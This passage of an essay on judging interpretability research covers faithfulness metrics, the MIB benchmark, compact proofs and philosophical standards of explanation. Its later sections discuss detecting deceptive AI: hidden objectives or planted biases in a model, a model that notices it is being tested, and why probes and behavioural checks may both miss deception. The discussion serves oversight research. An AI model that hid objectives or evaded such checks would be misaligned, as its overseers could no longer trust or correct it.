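Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. They replaced single connections instead of whole heads, took the replacement values from one other sentence instead of an average, or made replacements at every token. Depending on these choices, the score of 87% could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100%.

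A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2. If we average first, both have a preference of 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither sentence. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's score varied widely between sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

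The wording of the test sentences matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits limited to 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences about three people. All three scores are poor, so they are weak evidence about how well a good circuit would transfer, but they are a reason to specify the kind of sentence a circuit is supposed to work on.

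Miller and colleagues' experiment with a tiny transformer suggests that faithfulness scores aren't arbitrary, but depend on how the circuit is defined. Engineers had compiled this network from a known program that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are *x*. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros makes the network fail. Three automatic search methods recovered the right circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues had settled which kind of replacement defined it.

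Both answers are correct because the two replacements test different things. In GPT-2 small, setting activations to zero tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it produce a name, while replacing them with averages tests only for what it needs to choose between the names. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful if researchers say what they replaced and with what, but "87% faithful" alone is incomplete.

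### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues fixed these choices in advance so that researchers could compare methods. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes four tasks and keeps some test data private. One of its scores measures how far a method's circuits are from *f* = 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. On the task with the names, random circuits scored around 0.7 and the best methods between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model. On difficult science questions, the best score was 0.18.

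The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81 at picking out the circuit's connections. Reproducing a network's behaviour thus seems easier than finding the right parts. The choice of test still matters, because methods did best when they searched with the same kind of replacement that the benchmark uses.

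Another part of MIB tests whether researchers can locate a particular step in a calculation. To add 17 and 25 by the school method, we carry a 1. If a model does this too, we should be able to find where it stores the carried digit and swap in the value from 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. The answer should then change from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of such tests, and in Gemma 2 2B the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carried digit at all, or may store it in a form that the methods cannot detect.

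In multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the best method located the position of the right answer with success rates between 91% and 100% in the best layer of each of three models. The same benchmark can therefore support one natural hypothesis about a model and count against another. On this benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were also no better than plain neurons for locating such steps.

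Scores have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams found better circuits by combining several methods, or by discarding connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful from sample to sample. This makes it easier to find a circuit that behaves like the network, but researchers still have to work out what the circuit's parts represent.

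### Understanding as a short proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, in which an explanation has to help prove something about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

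We can prove how accurate such a network is without understanding how it works, by running it on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. An explanation of the network can make the proof shorter by letting us check many inputs at once. We must then assume that anything the explanation does not cover reduces accuracy as much as possible.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
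|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

Using more of the explanation made the proofs shorter, but it also weakened the guarantee, because the explanation is only approximately true of the network. We can judge the explanation by how much it weakens the guarantee. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A vague or false explanation would not help, because the short proof it gave would guarantee nothing useful, such as an accuracy of at least 0%.

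The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0, and three poorly understood parts of the network can each shift that lead by up to 0.4. In practice the shifts mostly cancel out, but the proof has to allow for a total shift of 1.2, so it cannot guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. The networks they studied have only one layer, with one attention head and no blocks of ordinary neurons, and it is unclear whether the approach can work for a language model.

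### Virtues and idealisations

Philosophers of science judge explanations by several qualities, called explanatory virtues. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, applies these to mechanistic interpretability. An explanation should be accurate (it fits the evidence), precise (it rules out more possibilities) and simple. "The label changes when the direction's value falls below zero" is more precise than "the direction affects the label", and easier to refute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs because these proofs directly reward accuracy and simplicity, while precise explanations allow stronger guarantees.

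These virtues can conflict. A list of every activation is perfectly accurate but not simple, and any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out or gets something wrong. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that such flaws need not count against an explanation, because scientists use idealisations on purpose. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still helps us understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Fleisher defends explanation tools that build a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Critics call the results rationalisations because the simple model works differently inside, and he replies that many respectable scientific models also work differently from the things they represent.

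But a merely plausible story is also simple and partly false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's own account of adding 36 and 59, in which it carries the 1, gives the right sum and is easy to follow. Calling it an idealisation would not make it a good explanation of how the model adds. The gas law gets the relevant dependence right, since pressure changes with temperature in roughly the way it describes. Physicists also know why it becomes unreliable at high pressures. The story about carrying gets the dependence wrong, because it predicts a carried digit that we could change, and Lindsey and colleagues found no such digit.

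Fleisher's defence therefore works only for explanations that correctly describe the dependence they are meant to explain. Researchers can make this testable by saying in advance which interventions' effects the explanation should predict and where they expect it to fail. If they call an explanation an idealisation only after it has failed, they could defend any explanation.

Another philosopher, Emily Sullivan, argues that a lack of evidence linking a model to the world limits what we can learn from it more than opacity does. Doctors have independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they do not know how it works. But if a network used photographs of faces to predict who would repay a loan, even a complete account of its neurons would not show that faces have anything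 to do with repayment.

Sullivan's argument is about using a network to understand something else. When we make a claim about the network itself, the link that would need evidence is the one between our interpretation and the network, and interventions can supply that evidence. But her point also limits what interpretability can achieve, because we could know exactly how the review model labels a film and still not know whether the film is good.

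### One claim, four uses

Suppose a researcher claims that the review model labels reviews using its sentiment direction. On new reviews, the direction's value predicts 95% of the model's labels. Moving the value to the opposite side changes 90% of the labels and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Random networks show neither effect. Whether this evidence is good enough depends on how the claim will be used.

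| Use | What the claim must get right | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing how the model works | The usual cause of the labels | Yes, if the researcher reports the exceptions |
| Predicting labels | The reviews we expect to see | For most reviews, but perhaps not for sarcastic ones |
| Repairing a fault | The effects of changing the direction | Yes, if the repair works and has no harmful side effects |
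| Assurance that the model hides nothing | Every route to a label | No |

A good description can yield predictions about new cases, but those predictions need separate testing. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so they predicted that the model would struggle if both names occurred twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model preferred the wrong one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The explanation was good enough to predict a weakness, although the researchers knew it was incomplete and found heads behaving on these sentences in ways the circuit did not describe.

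Fixing a model can require less understanding than describing it. If the model labels hotel reviews too positively, an engineer might lower the direction's value for those reviews and check that the labels improve. This could work whether the direction represents positive sentiment or approving words. Makelov and colleagues showed that a change can even work through a path the model does not normally use. The hotel labels would then be right even though the researcher's description was false.

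Assurance is different because the claim that nothing is hidden in the model covers the whole model. Its developers could have secretly trained it to favour one studio's films whenever a review mentions the director. An accurate account of the sentiment direction would not rule this out, because the bias could take another route. The 10% of labels that did not change show that the direction does not control every label. To rule out a hidden bias, the researcher would need the completeness claim that no other route exists, or at least that no other route could carry such a bias.

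More tests would provide only limited assurance. If 3,000 randomly chosen reviews reveal no exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions occur in fewer than about one review in a thousand. For a model that labels a million reviews a day, that still allows up to about a thousand exceptions daily. The estimate also holds only if future reviews resemble the tested ones, which they won't if someone deliberately writes a review to trigger the bias.

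Finding a hidden objective is easier than ruling one out, because a single discovery is enough to show that one exists. The teams that found the planted objective in Marks and colleagues' audit did not have to understand the rest of the model. If they had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the model had no hidden objective.

### Reliability and the detection of deception

Some hopes for interpretability depend on claims that an interpretation is complete. Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks" (tricks for making a model reveal dangerous information) and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. Developers who understood only nine out of ten jailbreaks could not promise to block them all.

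In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argued that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to tell whether superintelligent systems are safe. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and it is hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. He was equally doubtful about methods that study only behaviour, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He therefore recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

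How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests and activation probes each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, only 4% of deceptive models escape both, but if the same models fool both, 20% do. Probes read activations and behavioural tests read answers, so they may fail for different reasons. That is a good argument for using both, but someone would have to measure how much their failures overlap.

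Nanda's argument is about using interpretability for assurance, which requires very strong evidence. It gives no reason to doubt that Othello-GPT represents its board, and Nanda himself thinks interpretability is still worth investing in. Anyone who quotes his title as proof that networks are black boxes is applying the standard for assurance to claims that need much less evidence.

### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

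In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on problems that matter for safety. It now measures progress by success on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for those problems. The team advises researchers to begin with simple methods such as prompting and probes, and to develop complex ones only when these fail. It still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but suggests limiting the time spent on it and testing the results on a proxy task.

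In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on how a Claude Sonnet model detects when it is being tested. In that work, adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as boring but effective.

The pragmatic approach protects researchers from explanations that are satisfying but useless. But success on a task does not prove that an interpretation is true, as the hotel repair example shows. A proxy task can also be a poor substitute for the real problem. For example, a method that detects today's clumsy lies might fail on a model that lies better, and we may not predict the failure without some idea of why the method works.

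In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. He cites steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including work on networks trained with most of their weights at zero so that each part has few connections. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs in basic research will be useful, just as Newton could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics.

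This is a good reason for some researchers to pursue full understanding, but it does not show that they will achieve it. One reader replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the world is very detailed, and that AI systems absorb more of this detail than any person could hold in mind. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It argues that the pragmatists are right to test their ideas against actual behaviour and data, but that both programmes miss something important.

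The reader also considered a more modest version of Gao's goal, in which a person could answer any specific question about a model, given enough time. That would be enough for description, prediction and most repairs. For assurance, the person would also have to know which questions to ask. Someone who never thought to ask about the studio would not discover that the review model favours its films.
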